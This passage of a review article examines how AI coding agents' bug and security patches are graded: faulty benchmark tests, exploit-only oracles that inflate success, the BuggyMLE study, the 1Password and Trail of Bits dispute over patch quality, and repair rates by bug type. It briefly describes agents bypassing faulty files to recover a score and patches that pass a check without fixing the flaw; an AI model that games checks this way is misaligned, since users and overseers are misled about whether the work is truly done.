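OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026, partly because of faulty tests, although people had checked its 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems during training.

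*CVE-Bench*, a set of real security flaws, had the same fault on a smaller scale. Five of its tests rejected valid fixes, according to a correction in May 2026. Correcting them raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

The software that runs a benchmark can also reject correct patches. In one case that Le and colleagues describe, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a web framework, and improved an existing test in a file that the developers had also changed. The evaluation software could not insert the developers' test into the altered file, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in one complete run. In another case, a hidden safety check added about two minutes to every command an agent ran, and the resulting timeouts looked like failures of the model.

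These errors mainly make systems look less capable than they are. If the tests in the table above also rejected a fifth of the correct patches, the share of passing patches that are correct would fall only from 72% to 68% in one case and from 20% to 17% in the other.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A maintainer may refuse a working patch because it is hard to read or changes unrelated code, so this score is not the percentage of patches that were correct.

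### Patches that stop the crash but fail the developers' tests

Security benchmarks often use a single exploit (an input that triggers the flaw) as the oracle. A patch succeeds if the exploit no longer crashes the program. In October 2026, the news site Help Net Security reported that a third of such successes failed stricter tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). The article is based on the study by Le and colleagues at Northwestern University that describes the PHP and Fiber bugs.

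The dataset contains 112 security bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug comes with the tests that the developers added along with their own fix. These tests usually check inputs close to the bug, such as `range(9.9, '0')` in the PHP example. The table shows how often three Claude models passed each check.

| Model | Exploit stopped | Older tests passed | Developers' new tests passed | Exploit-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
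|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Nearly every patch passed the project's older tests, so those tests were almost no help in telling good patches from bad ones. This is unsurprising, since they had not caught the original bug either.

Le and colleagues also tried including the exploit in the agent's prompt. In the Go projects, where the exploit was a short, readable program that showed which function to call, this raised the share of exploits stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Among patches that stopped the exploit, the share that also passed the developers' tests fell from about 60% to about 51%, so stopping the exploit became weaker evidence that a patch was correct.

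In the C and C++ projects, instructions for building and testing the program raised the share of exploits stopped from 72% to 92%, but the pass rate on the developers' tests only from 28% to 36%. The same agent can therefore get very different scores on two benchmarks because only one includes instructions for compiling the code.

The 32.7% figure only approximates the share of wrong patches. The developers wrote their tests with their own fix in mind, so a valid patch that takes a different approach may fail them, and a patch with other mistakes may still pass.

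### Recovering a score without fixing every bug

Some programs get a score instead of a pass or fail, and a repaired program can score well and still contain bugs. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in machine-learning projects. An agent inserted bugs into 22 working projects that each train a model for a task from the competition site Kaggle. A second agent then had to repair each project without a description of the bugs. The score measures how well the trained model predicts data it has not seen.

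A full repair had to meet three conditions. The score had to reach at least 99% of the original. The project had to keep using the files that contained the bugs, so that an agent could not bypass them. A language model also had to compare the repair with a record of the inserted bug and judge it a real fix rather than a workaround.

The results for Claude Opus 5.5 show how far the score and the repair can diverge.

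| Bugs inserted | Average share of the score recovered | Projects fully repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 13.6% |
| 23–60 | 77.8% | 9.1% |

With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 recovered the score in 64% of the projects but fully repaired only three of the 22 (14%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered less of the score on average (86.4%) but fully repaired seven projects, so ranking the two models by score alone would wrongly put Opus 5.5 ahead on full repairs.

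An agent with an independent 82% chance of fixing each of ten bugs would fix all ten only 14% of the time. Opus 5.5's low rate of full repair therefore does not mean that it left most of the bugs unfixed.

Agents had particular trouble with bugs that did not affect the score they could see while working. One bug shifted the labels by one position when the program wrote its final predictions, which left the visible score at 0.953 but reduced the score on the hidden test data to 0.017.

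An agent may also make up for a remaining bug by improving something else. After Opus 5.5 repaired projects with one inserted bug, they ranked on average at the 57th percentile of the Kaggle competitions, compared with the 49th for the original bug-free projects. Some of the inserted bugs are debatable because they resemble poor but reasonable design choices, but the judge still required a fix for each one.

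*SecProbe* (2026) found a similar gap between partial and complete success on 353 security tasks. The highest average score after repair was 76 out of 100, but no agent passed every check in more than 30% of its runs. The vulnerable code already scored 44.5 before any repair, so a score of 60 is only a small improvement.

Wu and colleagues also used their method to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,100 successful repairs by larger models, then used reinforcement learning on 40 projects, moving from small sets of changes to larger ones. The reward depended on the recovered score, the check against bypassing faulty files, and the share of bugs that the judge marked as fixed. They trained other versions only on easy or only on hard tasks. The table gives the share of projects fully repaired and, in the last column, the share of ordinary software issues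 resolved.

| Training | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.0% | 4.5% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Easy tasks only | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Hard tasks only | 22.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 22.0% |
| All difficulties | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 33.0% |

Training on tasks of all difficulties made the model better at fixing machine-learning bugs and bugs in other software, but training only on easy tasks made it significantly worse at ordinary issues than before. The mixture of difficulties may not explain the whole difference, because the version trained on all difficulties was also trained on about three times as many example repairs. The experiment also does not show how much the strict reward helped, since no version was trained on the score alone.

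### The 2026 dispute over security patches

A public dispute in 2026 centred on the choice of oracle. In August, the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. They selected six serious flaws, in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging server ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. The flaws had become public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Fixing each one required non-trivial changes across several files, functions or code paths.

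ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches. For each flaw, the researchers combined three setups, ranging from a single attempt to free exploration, with nine prompts, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. Each combination produced 20 patches, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, and had both models grade the rest.

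A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

- 26.0% of the patches succeeded.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

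Many of the failed patches blocked the route that the exploit used but missed a parallel route to the same flaw. More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to a component that could run arbitrary commands. The sound fix was to replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often filtered certain characters out of the input instead, and an attacker might find an input that the filter misses.

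The success rate was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information, but 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause of the bug or how to fix it. Yamashita (2026), reporting on the revised study for the Japanese site ITmedia NEWS, gives a rate of 24.7% without a suggested fix and 7.4% with a plausible but wrong one. Some models followed the wrong suggestion even after their own tools had returned evidence against it.

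The security company Trail of Bits replied in September in a post, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. It objected that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the study used only default reasoning settings. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the post's main result was that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

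The two headline figures measure different things. The 86% is the share of patches that stop one known attack, so the share of complete fixes can be no higher. The 26% is an average over good and bad prompts for six difficult flaws, and it counts only patches that also leave behaviour unchanged. The objection to the prompts is fair, but the prompts explain only part of the difference, because correct information raised the success rate only to 31%. Allowing tests in every run and using stronger reasoning settings might have raised it further.

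More seriously, the 26% figure depends on grades from the same two models that wrote the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, draws attention to figures in the paper itself. The automated grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, 248 of 783 patches repeated a bug in the kernel developers' first fix, which the graders had used as their model answer. The graders caught only 24 of those patches. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw elsewhere, and the graders passed many of them. In these two cases, the study probably overstated the success rate.

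Trail of Bits and 1Password both had an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's own programme for fixing open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised that programme's patches. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in the programme and had previously employed all three of the 1Password paper's authors. She also criticises the paper for overlooking earlier research. 1Password revised the paper in October and accepted that its constraints may have limited what the agents could do.

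The evidence does not establish how often a well-equipped agent completely fixes a complex flaw. The study also has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether programmers would have done better on these six. Its description of how patches fail is more reliable than its percentages, and the mruby and PHP examples show similar mistakes.

### Checking a patch with generated tests

Patch-correctness assessment is the task of separating correct patches from overfitting ones. The most direct method is to run more tests, which software can generate. Shen and colleagues did this for 213 flaws in C and C++ programs using fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs.

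They generated variants of the supplied exploit that followed nearly the same path through the program, which gave a median of 33 new exploits per flaw in ten minutes. Another ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing added a median of four. A patch had to stop all of these exploits, produce the same output as a trusted fix on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. The table shows the share of flaws for which an agent's patch passed each stage.

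| Agent and model | Supplied exploit | New exploits as well | Normal behaviour as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

These agents have nearly the same success rate when their patches are tested only against the supplied exploit, but the two models in OpenHands differ by 16 percentage points on the full set of checks. Across 11 agents, testing only against the supplied exploit inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

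That factor is probably smaller for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose proper fix lies away from the crash site. For such flaws, a guard at the crash site is most likely to be wrong. *CWE-bench* (2026) also checks both the exploit and normal behaviour, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of single attempts on it without a description of the flaw.

Software can easily generate a test input such as `find([3, 5, 8], 3)`, but something still has to supply the right answer. This is known as the oracle problem. A crash is wrong whatever the input, so new exploits can serve as tests without an expected answer. For harmless inputs, the expected output can come from a fixed version of the program, which exists in a benchmark but not for a new bug. If it came from the faulty program instead, the test would expect the wrong answer wherever the bug affects the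 output. A language model can write the expected answers, as several of the agents in the previous section do, but it may misunderstand the bug in the same way when writing the test and the patch.

Better checking also doesn't improve the patches that agents generate. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents, and raising the spending limit up to fivefold made little difference.

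### Comparing patches

When the developers' fix is available, a researcher can compare a candidate patch with it. Correct patches can be written differently, so comparing behaviour works better than comparing text. AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) built for crashes found by fuzzing, compares values inside functions. Shen and colleagues point out that this can reject good patches, because two programs may reach the same result through different intermediate values. Shen and colleagues instead compare the program's state only after it has finished processing the input.

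Mistakes in the developers' fix also affect any comparison with it. Shen and colleagues checked every fix by hand and discarded flaws whose official fix did not remove the cause. More often, they had to remove unrelated changes from the fix.

For a new bug, a system can only compare candidate patches with each other. The repair system Co-PatcheR improved its results this way, by choosing the most common patch among those with equal test results. A majority vote fails when the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, which is more likely on hard bugs.

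### Writing a specification

A specification states what a program must do for every input instead of a few chosen ones. For the binary search, it could require that

- if the function returns a position i of 0 or more, then a[i] = x;
- if it returns −1, then x does not occur in a.

If a computer-checked proof shows that a patched program always finishes and meets this specification for every sorted list, no hidden input that is a sorted list can make it fail. The hard-coded patch fails the first condition, and the overfitting patch `hi = len(a)` from the first section fails the second.

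The proof covers only what the specification includes. It assumes a sorted list, so it doesn't apply if another part of the program passes an unsorted one. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, gives a similar example in which a program runs downloaded data safely as long as the data meets certain conditions. If an attacker takes over the website that supplies the data, those conditions may no longer hold, in which case the proof no longer guarantees that the program is safe.

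Some requirements appear nowhere in the code. Saxe describes a hospital database that should be open only to certain doctors but also lets in nurse practitioners. A tool cannot determine whether this is a bug unless someone gives it the hospital's rules. None of the security studies above measured how many wrong patches a formal specification would catch, so the practical benefit of specifications for repair is less clear than that of generated tests.

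### Human review

Reviewers can use knowledge missing from the tests, and they find errors that automatic checks miss. Shen and colleagues cite a study of the competition flaws mentioned earlier, in which 16% to 38% of the patches from two systems were wrong even though they passed every automatic check.

However, review takes time, and it takes longer when more of the patches are wrong. If 20% of plausible patches are correct, as in the harder case above, a reviewer reads five on average to find a correct one. In the 1Password study, each attempt cost between $2 and $3, including automatic validation but not the work of confirming that the fix was complete. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch often knows enough to write the fix. They did not measure this, but it suggests that reviewing a generated patch instead of writing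 one saves the most effort on simple bugs.

People also approve wrong patches. The kernel developers' first fix for the Linux flaw introduced a new bug, which they corrected in the next commit. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, and their version let any client crash the server.

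## Which kinds of bug are repaired and which are not

Success rates vary widely between kinds of bug, which an overall rate does not show. One early system fixed all 17 wrong operators in a test set but none of the 129 bugs that required several new statements. Newer models have narrowed some of these differences, and the causes are hard to tell apart.

### How researchers classify repairs

Researchers usually classify a repair by looking at the developer's patch. They may record

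- which element it changes, such as an operator, a variable, a function call or a whole statement;
- whether the original code was incorrect, missing or redundant, so that the patch replaces, inserts or deletes code;
- how large the edit is, in tokens, lines, hunks or kinds of change to the syntax tree.

Security researchers also sort bugs by CWE type, which describes the flaw rather than the patch. CWE-78, for example, covers programs that let a user's input become part of an operating system command. A developer might fix such a flaw by checking the input or by calling a safer function.

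A bug can belong to different categories depending on how the developer fixed it. In the binary search from the first section, changing `<` to `<=` corrects a wrong operator in one hunk. The alternative fix removes redundant code in two hunks by deleting `- 1` from two lines. Success rates by category therefore depend partly on which fixes the developers chose.

### Nine early systems on the same bugs

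*Benchmarking and Categorizing the Performance of Neural Program Repair Systems for Java*, by Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), gives the clearest breakdown of early systems. Published scores were hard to compare because each system had been trained on different data, so they retrained nine systems on the same 144,641 Java bug fixes, excluding any from the projects in the test set. Five were translation models trained from scratch. The other four, including RewardRepair, started from small models already trained on large amounts of code.

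The test set contained 391 single-hunk bugs from Defects4J, QuixBugs and Bears, a collection of bugs found during automated builds. Each system received the exact faulty line and proposed 300 candidate patches. At least two students checked every plausible patch, and one objection was enough to reject it.

The table gives the result of the best system for each kind of bug. It omits five kinds with six or fewer bugs each.

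| What was wrong | Bugs | Fixed by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | 17 | 17 (100%) |
| Redundant expression | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Wrong number | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Missing part of a statement | 13 | 7 (54%) |
| Wrong variable | 27 | 13 (48%) |
| Missing null check | 11 | 5 (45%) |
| Missing variable | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Wrong function call | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Wrong whole statement or expression | 28 | 5 (18%) |
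| Missing function call | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Missing true/false condition | 23 | 4 (17%) |
| Wrong part of a statement | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Several wrong statements | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| Missing whole statement or expression | 42 | 3 (7%) |
| Several missing statements | 129 | 3 (2%) |

No single system was best at fixing every kind of bug. CodeT5 fixed the most bugs overall, 73 (19%), but only 13 of the 17 wrong operators. SequenceR, a translation model from 2019, fixed all 17. If a user could always pick the right system for each bug, the total would rise from 73 to 95.

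The best repair rates were 60% for bugs caused by redundant code, 35% for incorrect code and 10% for missing code. The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from only ten bugs. Missing code accounts for 245 of the 391 bugs, which explains much of why the overall scores were so low.

Success also fell as the required edit grew. The best systems fixed up to half of the bugs that needed a change to one token or to part of a statement. The best rate was 13% for bugs that needed a change to a whole statement and 3% for those that needed changes to several statements.

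Zhong and colleagues conclude that the systems were poor at writing new code. They suggest training first on short insertions and then on longer ones. They noticed that the systems that did best on longer fixes took a whole method or class as input but generated only the changed lines.

### What newer models have changed

These systems are now obsolete. In the 2025 evaluation described earlier, Sun and colleagues tested four larger open models and told them only which function was faulty. The strongest, DeepSeek-Coder, correctly fixed 45% of the bugs in small student programs written in C, 22% in Java and Python contest programs, and 17% to 22% in the two parts of Defects4J. It fixed only 6% of the bugs in BugsCpp, which come from real C and C++ projects.

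The faulty functions that the models repaired were typically shorter than those they failed to repair, and success dropped sharply above 100 lines. All four models failed on a BugsCpp bug that closely resembles one in Defects4J but is in a function of 166 lines instead of 51. About 76% of DeepSeek-Coder's patches for this bug changed the wrong place and 20% did not compile, so the model rarely attempted the right edit.

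Sun and colleagues also counted the edits in successful repairs. In Java, the models most often changed expressions with an operator between two values (175 times) and `if` statements (135 times). The study gives no matching counts for failed repairs, so these figures don't show which edits were easy. An edit may be common because many bugs need it.

Bugs that need edits to a few lines are much less of an obstacle than they used to be. Liu and colleagues compared repair with and without fault locations on C++ contest programs, including only fixes of up to five lines. They counted a bug as repaired if any combination of their two tools and three inexpensive models produced a patch that passed the tests.

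| Fix required | Bugs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One line in one hunk | 251 | 78.5% |
| Several lines in one hunk | 226 | 50.0% |
| One line in each of several hunks | 67 | 58.2% |
| Several hunks, at least one with several lines | 96 | 50.0% |

The differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant, so in these programs fixing a second hunk was no harder than fixing a second line. The number of different kinds of change to the syntax tree mattered more. The models repaired 75% of the bugs that needed one kind, about 55% of those that needed two or three, and 39% of those that needed all four. GPT-5 repaired 83% of the bugs in the harder subset described earlier, which contained no one-line fixes.

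Fixes spread over several places in a real project remain much harder. In *BRIEF*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two repair systems on all 835 bugs in Defects4J 2.0, with and without a written repair plan. To make the plan, a model reads the code comments, the failing tests and the surrounding code, then states what the program should do, what is wrong and where the change belongs. A separate call to the same model checks the plan against this evidence. The table shows the correct fixes with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna.

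| System | Single-hunk bugs (463) | Multi-hunk bugs (372) |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 54 (12%) | 5 (1%) |
| RepairAgent with a plan | 202 (44%) | 54 (15%) |
| ReinFix | 184 (40%) | 19 (5%) |
| ReinFix with a plan | 288 (62%) | 39 (10%) |

The best result on single-hunk bugs is more than three times the 19% that CodeT5 achieved on a similar set, while the best on multi-hunk bugs is 15%. The benefit of the plan is less certain for RepairAgent, because it fixed 59 bugs without a plan, far fewer than the 164 its developers reported with the much older GPT-3.5.

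Models repaired multi-hunk bugs at much higher rates in the contest programs than in Defects4J, so the number of hunks cannot be the only thing that makes these bugs hard to repair. The contest programs were small, their fixes were short, and the models were given the exact faulty lines. The contest study also counted every patch that passed the tests as a repair, while Su and colleagues checked whether the patches were correct.

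The newer studies sort bugs by size or length, so they do not show whether missing code is still harder to repair than incorrect code. Redundant code used to be easier to repair, but that may no longer be true. Su and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to add code even when a task requires deleting it, so their plans specify whether to add, remove or change code.

### Success by type of security flaw

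*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured success by type of weakness (CWE). The researchers used AI agents to turn public records of vulnerabilities into working test environments, then checked the results by hand. Their benchmark has 190 tasks in 14 programming languages. Each task gives the agent being tested a report written like an ordinary user's complaint. A successful patch must stop the attack and keep the rest of the program working.

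The researchers ran ten models from 2025 in several agent programs. The best combination of model and agent, Claude Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2, solved 42.3% of the tasks. The table gives average success over all combinations for some common types.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | run operating system commands | 6 | 46.6% |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | use functions or data without permission | 9 | 27.1% |
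| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | put scripts into a web page that others view | 25 | 25.1% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | reach files outside the permitted folder | 11 | 17.9% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | run code inside the program | 12 | 10.8% |

Luo and colleagues suggest that models do well when a flaw has a recognisable pattern and a standard fix, as command injection often does, and do poorly when they have to reason about the whole system. This is plausible, but the ranking also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 30.6% of the code injection flaws, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 4.2%. The two were much closer on access control, at 44.2% and 33.8%.

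The small number of tasks is a more serious problem. The 46.6% success rate for command injection comes from six vulnerabilities. Running many models on the same six gives a precise average for those six, but it is weak evidence about command injection in general. Within that type, the success rate was 67.6% in JavaScript and 5.9% in Python. With 34 combinations of agent and model, these rates match 23 and 2 successes out of 34, so each probably describes a single vulnerability.

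### Four possible causes

**Edit length.** Longer fixes are harder to generate because one wrong token can ruin a patch. If a model had a 90% chance of choosing each token correctly, it would complete a one-token fix 90% of the time, a ten-token fix 35% of the time and a forty-token fix 1.5% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since a long patch can usually be written correctly in several ways. Short fixes also have fewer possible candidates, so a system with 300 attempts can easily test every comparison operator.

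A fix may need a name or value that the prompt lacks, and some error messages supply more of this information than others. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models tried to correct their own short Python programs. They repaired about 77% of name errors, where the message identifies the undefined name, and 66% of syntax errors. They repaired about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, and about 63% of such programs on another set of problems, which were shorter.

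Sometimes the code gives little sign of what the program is supposed to do. Su and colleagues describe a bug in Apache Commons CLI, a library that reads command-line options. Users may choose only one option from certain groups, but the program failed to check whether they had already chosen another, so every existing line could look reasonable. Although a comment in the code described the rule, RepairAgent used up its budget without finding a fix. It succeeded with a plan that stated the rule and where to apply it.

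A model's training data contains many examples of developers correcting a comparison operator, but few, if any, of the particular ten lines of code that one project needs.

### Why success rates by category do not separate them

Each of the four causes would explain the rates at the top and bottom of the table of early systems, 100% for correcting an operator and 2% for adding several statements, so these rates don't show which cause matters most. Correcting an operator is a short edit that needs no new name. The surrounding code often indicates the intended comparison, and the training data contains many similar fixes. A fix that adds several statements is long, often uses names from elsewhere in the project and may implement a rule that appears nowhere in the code. Its exact content is also likely to be rare in the training data.

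Splitting the categories further helps a little. If adding code is hard in itself, models should repair missing code less often than incorrect code when the edits are the same size. These are Zhong and colleagues' results for CodeT5.

| Size of the edit | Incorrect code | Missing code |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a statement | 3 of 18 (17%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Whole statement or expression | 4 of 28 (14%) | 3 of 42 (7%) |
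| Several statements | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 129 (2%) |

Missing code was easier to repair than incorrect code when the edits were smallest. It was harder to repair when the edits were larger, as expected, though the numbers are small. Over half of the missing-code bugs needed several statements, compared with 7 of the 136 incorrect-code bugs. At least part of the difference between the 10% and 35% repair rates therefore comes from the size of the edits rather than the need to add code.

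Differences in the mix of bugs can reverse a comparison, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Luo and colleagues found that the success rate was 14.7 percentage points higher for vulnerabilities from outside GitHub than for those from GitHub. But many of the outside projects were simple teaching examples with SQL injection flaws, which have a standard fix. Among SQL injection flaws alone, the success rate was higher for GitHub projects (46.1%) than for outside projects (32.4%).

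The same study examined whether programming languages differ in difficulty. The models solved 30.7% of the PHP tasks and 23.4% of the C tasks. The researchers calculated that these rates would be 29.7% and 23.7% if only the mix of CWE types mattered, and they conclude that the flaw types explain most of the difference. However, the calculation is partly circular because 32 of the 74 CWE types in the benchmark occur only once, and for those the predicted rate is the result on that one task.

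How hard a type of bug is to repair can also depend on the set of programs. *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026) tested models on programs that software converts into hardware designs, and found very different repair rates for the same type of bug in different sets of programs. The repair rate for "wrong operator" or "code injection" bugs on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

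### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

Causes are easier to identify when the bugs stay the same and only one condition changes. Sun and colleagues used student programs that other researchers had translated from C into Java. DeepSeek-Coder fixed 135 of the 297 C programs and 125 of the Java versions. Programming language alone had little effect here, so it probably does not explain most of the difference between Defects4J and BugsCpp.

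Su and colleagues removed one source of information at a time from the repair plans. RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna fixed 256 bugs with all the sources, 113 without the comments that describe what the code should do, 91 without the surrounding code and 82 without the failing tests. This is good evidence that information about the failure and the intended behaviour affects success. The study gives only totals for these experiments, so we can't tell how much of the difference between categories of bug comes from such information.

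The way the information was presented mattered too. RepairAgent fixed 127 bugs when given all the evidence without a plan, and 216 when a model had first turned that evidence into an unchecked plan. Some failures that seem to come from missing information may therefore come from not connecting the available facts.

*Active-SWE* (2026) withheld the issue report from coding agents, which then had to find the bug as well as fix it. They fixed fewer bugs than agents that had the report. Success varied between kinds of bug, but each model took a similar number of steps on all of them, so the models did not seem to fail more on some kinds merely because they gave up sooner.

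A wrong diagnosis can stop a model from repairing a bug even when the fix is easy to write. Sun and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder to analyse each bug and then added its analysis to the prompt. On the Java contest programs, its correct fixes fell from 118 to 63. One of these bugs needed only `>` changed to `>=` in a condition that added the last digits of two numbers. The analysis wrongly blamed numbers divisible by 10, and the model changed the code accordingly. A table of results by bug category counts this as a failure to fix a wrong operator, although the difficulty was in the diagnosis.

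Rarity is the hardest cause to isolate, because testing it directly means changing the model's training data. Older results on security flaws suggest that rarity is not the only cause. In *Pre-trained Model-based Automated Software Vulnerability Repair*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five small models and tested them on 1,706 vulnerable functions. The most common flaw type, improper handling of memory bounds (CWE-119), had 386 examples in the test set, but the models reproduced the developer's fix for only 30% of them on average. For flaws that expose sensitive information (CWE-200), which had 64 examples, the average was 59%. A common flaw type can still require many different fixes, so the next section looks at how often a model has seen similar repairs as well as similar flaws.

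## How training-data frequency shapes which repairs succeed

The frequency of a fix in training data affects which patch a model is most likely to write. Public code contains huge numbers of commits that add a null check, for example, but very few that correct how one particular library frees its buffers. Whether a repair succeeds also depends on several other factors, and some common flaws remain very hard to repair.

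### Why training favours common fixes

Training lowers the total negative log-likelihood of the examples, so a fix that appears in many examples has more influence on the model. Suppose that 301 training bugs look identical to the model. The developers used fix A for 300 of them and fix B for one. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its loss on these bugs is

−300 log q − log(1 − q).

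The loss is lowest when 300/q = 1/(1 − q), which gives q = 300/301. The model does best by reproducing the frequencies in its data.

Real bugs are rarely identical, and a model that can distinguish bugs that need repair A from those that need repair B learns separate repair frequencies for each group. But if the training data contains only one example of repair B, the model has to learn the difference from that example.

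In a made-up example, a program looks up a user's record with `cache.get(id)` and crashes if it finds nothing. The most common fix for such crashes is to skip missing records, which is wrong here because the record exists on disk. The right fix is to call the project's own function, `cache.load(id)`. Based on its training data alone, the model gives the wrong fix a probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.001. These starting probabilities are called the prior.

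A nearby comment explains that `get` finds only records already in memory. Suppose that such a comment is 50 times as likely in programs that need `load` as in programs that should skip the record. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the right fix against the wrong one are then

(0.001 / 0.3) × 50 = 1/6.

With the comment, the right fix has one seventh (14%) of the probability that the two fixes share, so the wrong one is still the most likely output. But if the model draws ten samples, each containing one of these two fixes, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, or 79%. Without the comment, the right fix has only 0.3% of the shared probability, so ten samples include it about 3% of the time, and reaching 79% would take about 460 samples.

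Sampling helps only if the tests separate the right patch from wrong ones. A test that checks the returned record would reject the common fix. If the tests check only that the program doesn't crash, both fixes pass, and a tool that stops at the first passing patch delivers the right one 14% of the time, no matter how many samples it is allowed to draw.

Prenner and Robbes (2025), in *Extracting Fix Ingredients using Language Models*, describe a similar case in Defects4J. Fixing a bug in the charting library JFreeChart requires calling the project's own `htmlEscape` method. Given the faulty method, its comment and the error message, GPT-3.5 called a similar method from Apache Commons, a popular library that JFreeChart does not use, so the patch would not compile. When the researchers made the model use the project's own names, it wrote a correct patch.

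### Common and rare errors in TFix

TFix, a dataset of about 105,000 JavaScript fixes, allows a detailed comparison of error frequency and repair success. A static analyser, which checks code without running it, sorted the errors into 52 types, each with between 10 and 16,166 examples.

*RAP-Gen* (Wang, Joty and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy for each type. The system fine-tunes a 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5 and shows it one similar past fix for each bug. A repair counted as correct only if it matched the developer's fix exactly, apart from spacing. The table shows a selection of types.

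| Error | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| `new` used with `Symbol` | 10 | 100% |
| Comparison with negative zero | 13 | 0% |
| Missing or wrong call to a parent constructor | 464 | 70% |
| Leftover `debugger` statement | 4,164 | 94% |
| Unnecessary semicolon | 5,969 | 84% |
| Undeclared variable | 10,636 | 27% |
| `this` used where it has no value | 16,166 | 44% |

Accuracy averages 49.0% for the 26 rarer bug types and 58.2% for the 26 more common ones. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy is only about 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The test set contains about a tenth of the examples, so the results for the rarest types come from one or two bugs each. Leaving out the 12 types with fewer than 200 examples raises the average for the rarer half to 54.5%, which removes more than half of the difference.

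The kind of fix seems to matter more than the number of training examples. A leftover `debugger` statement only needs deleting, but an undeclared variable may need a declaration, an import or a corrected spelling, and the model sees only the faulty line and one line on each side.

RAP-Gen deleted the faulty line for 18% of the test bugs, and 97% of those deletions were correct. Developers deleted it for 23%. Deletion is the most common fix, so a model that relied mainly on common fixes should overuse it. RAP-Gen had the error message for each bug, which often makes it clear whether the line should be deleted.

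### Rare names

The effect of frequency is clearer for the names that a fix needs. Prenner and Robbes trained a small version of CodeT5 on 510,851 single-statement Python bugs and tested it on another 85,776, allowing five candidate patches for each. About 44% of the bugs in this collection need at least one name that does not appear in the faulty code.

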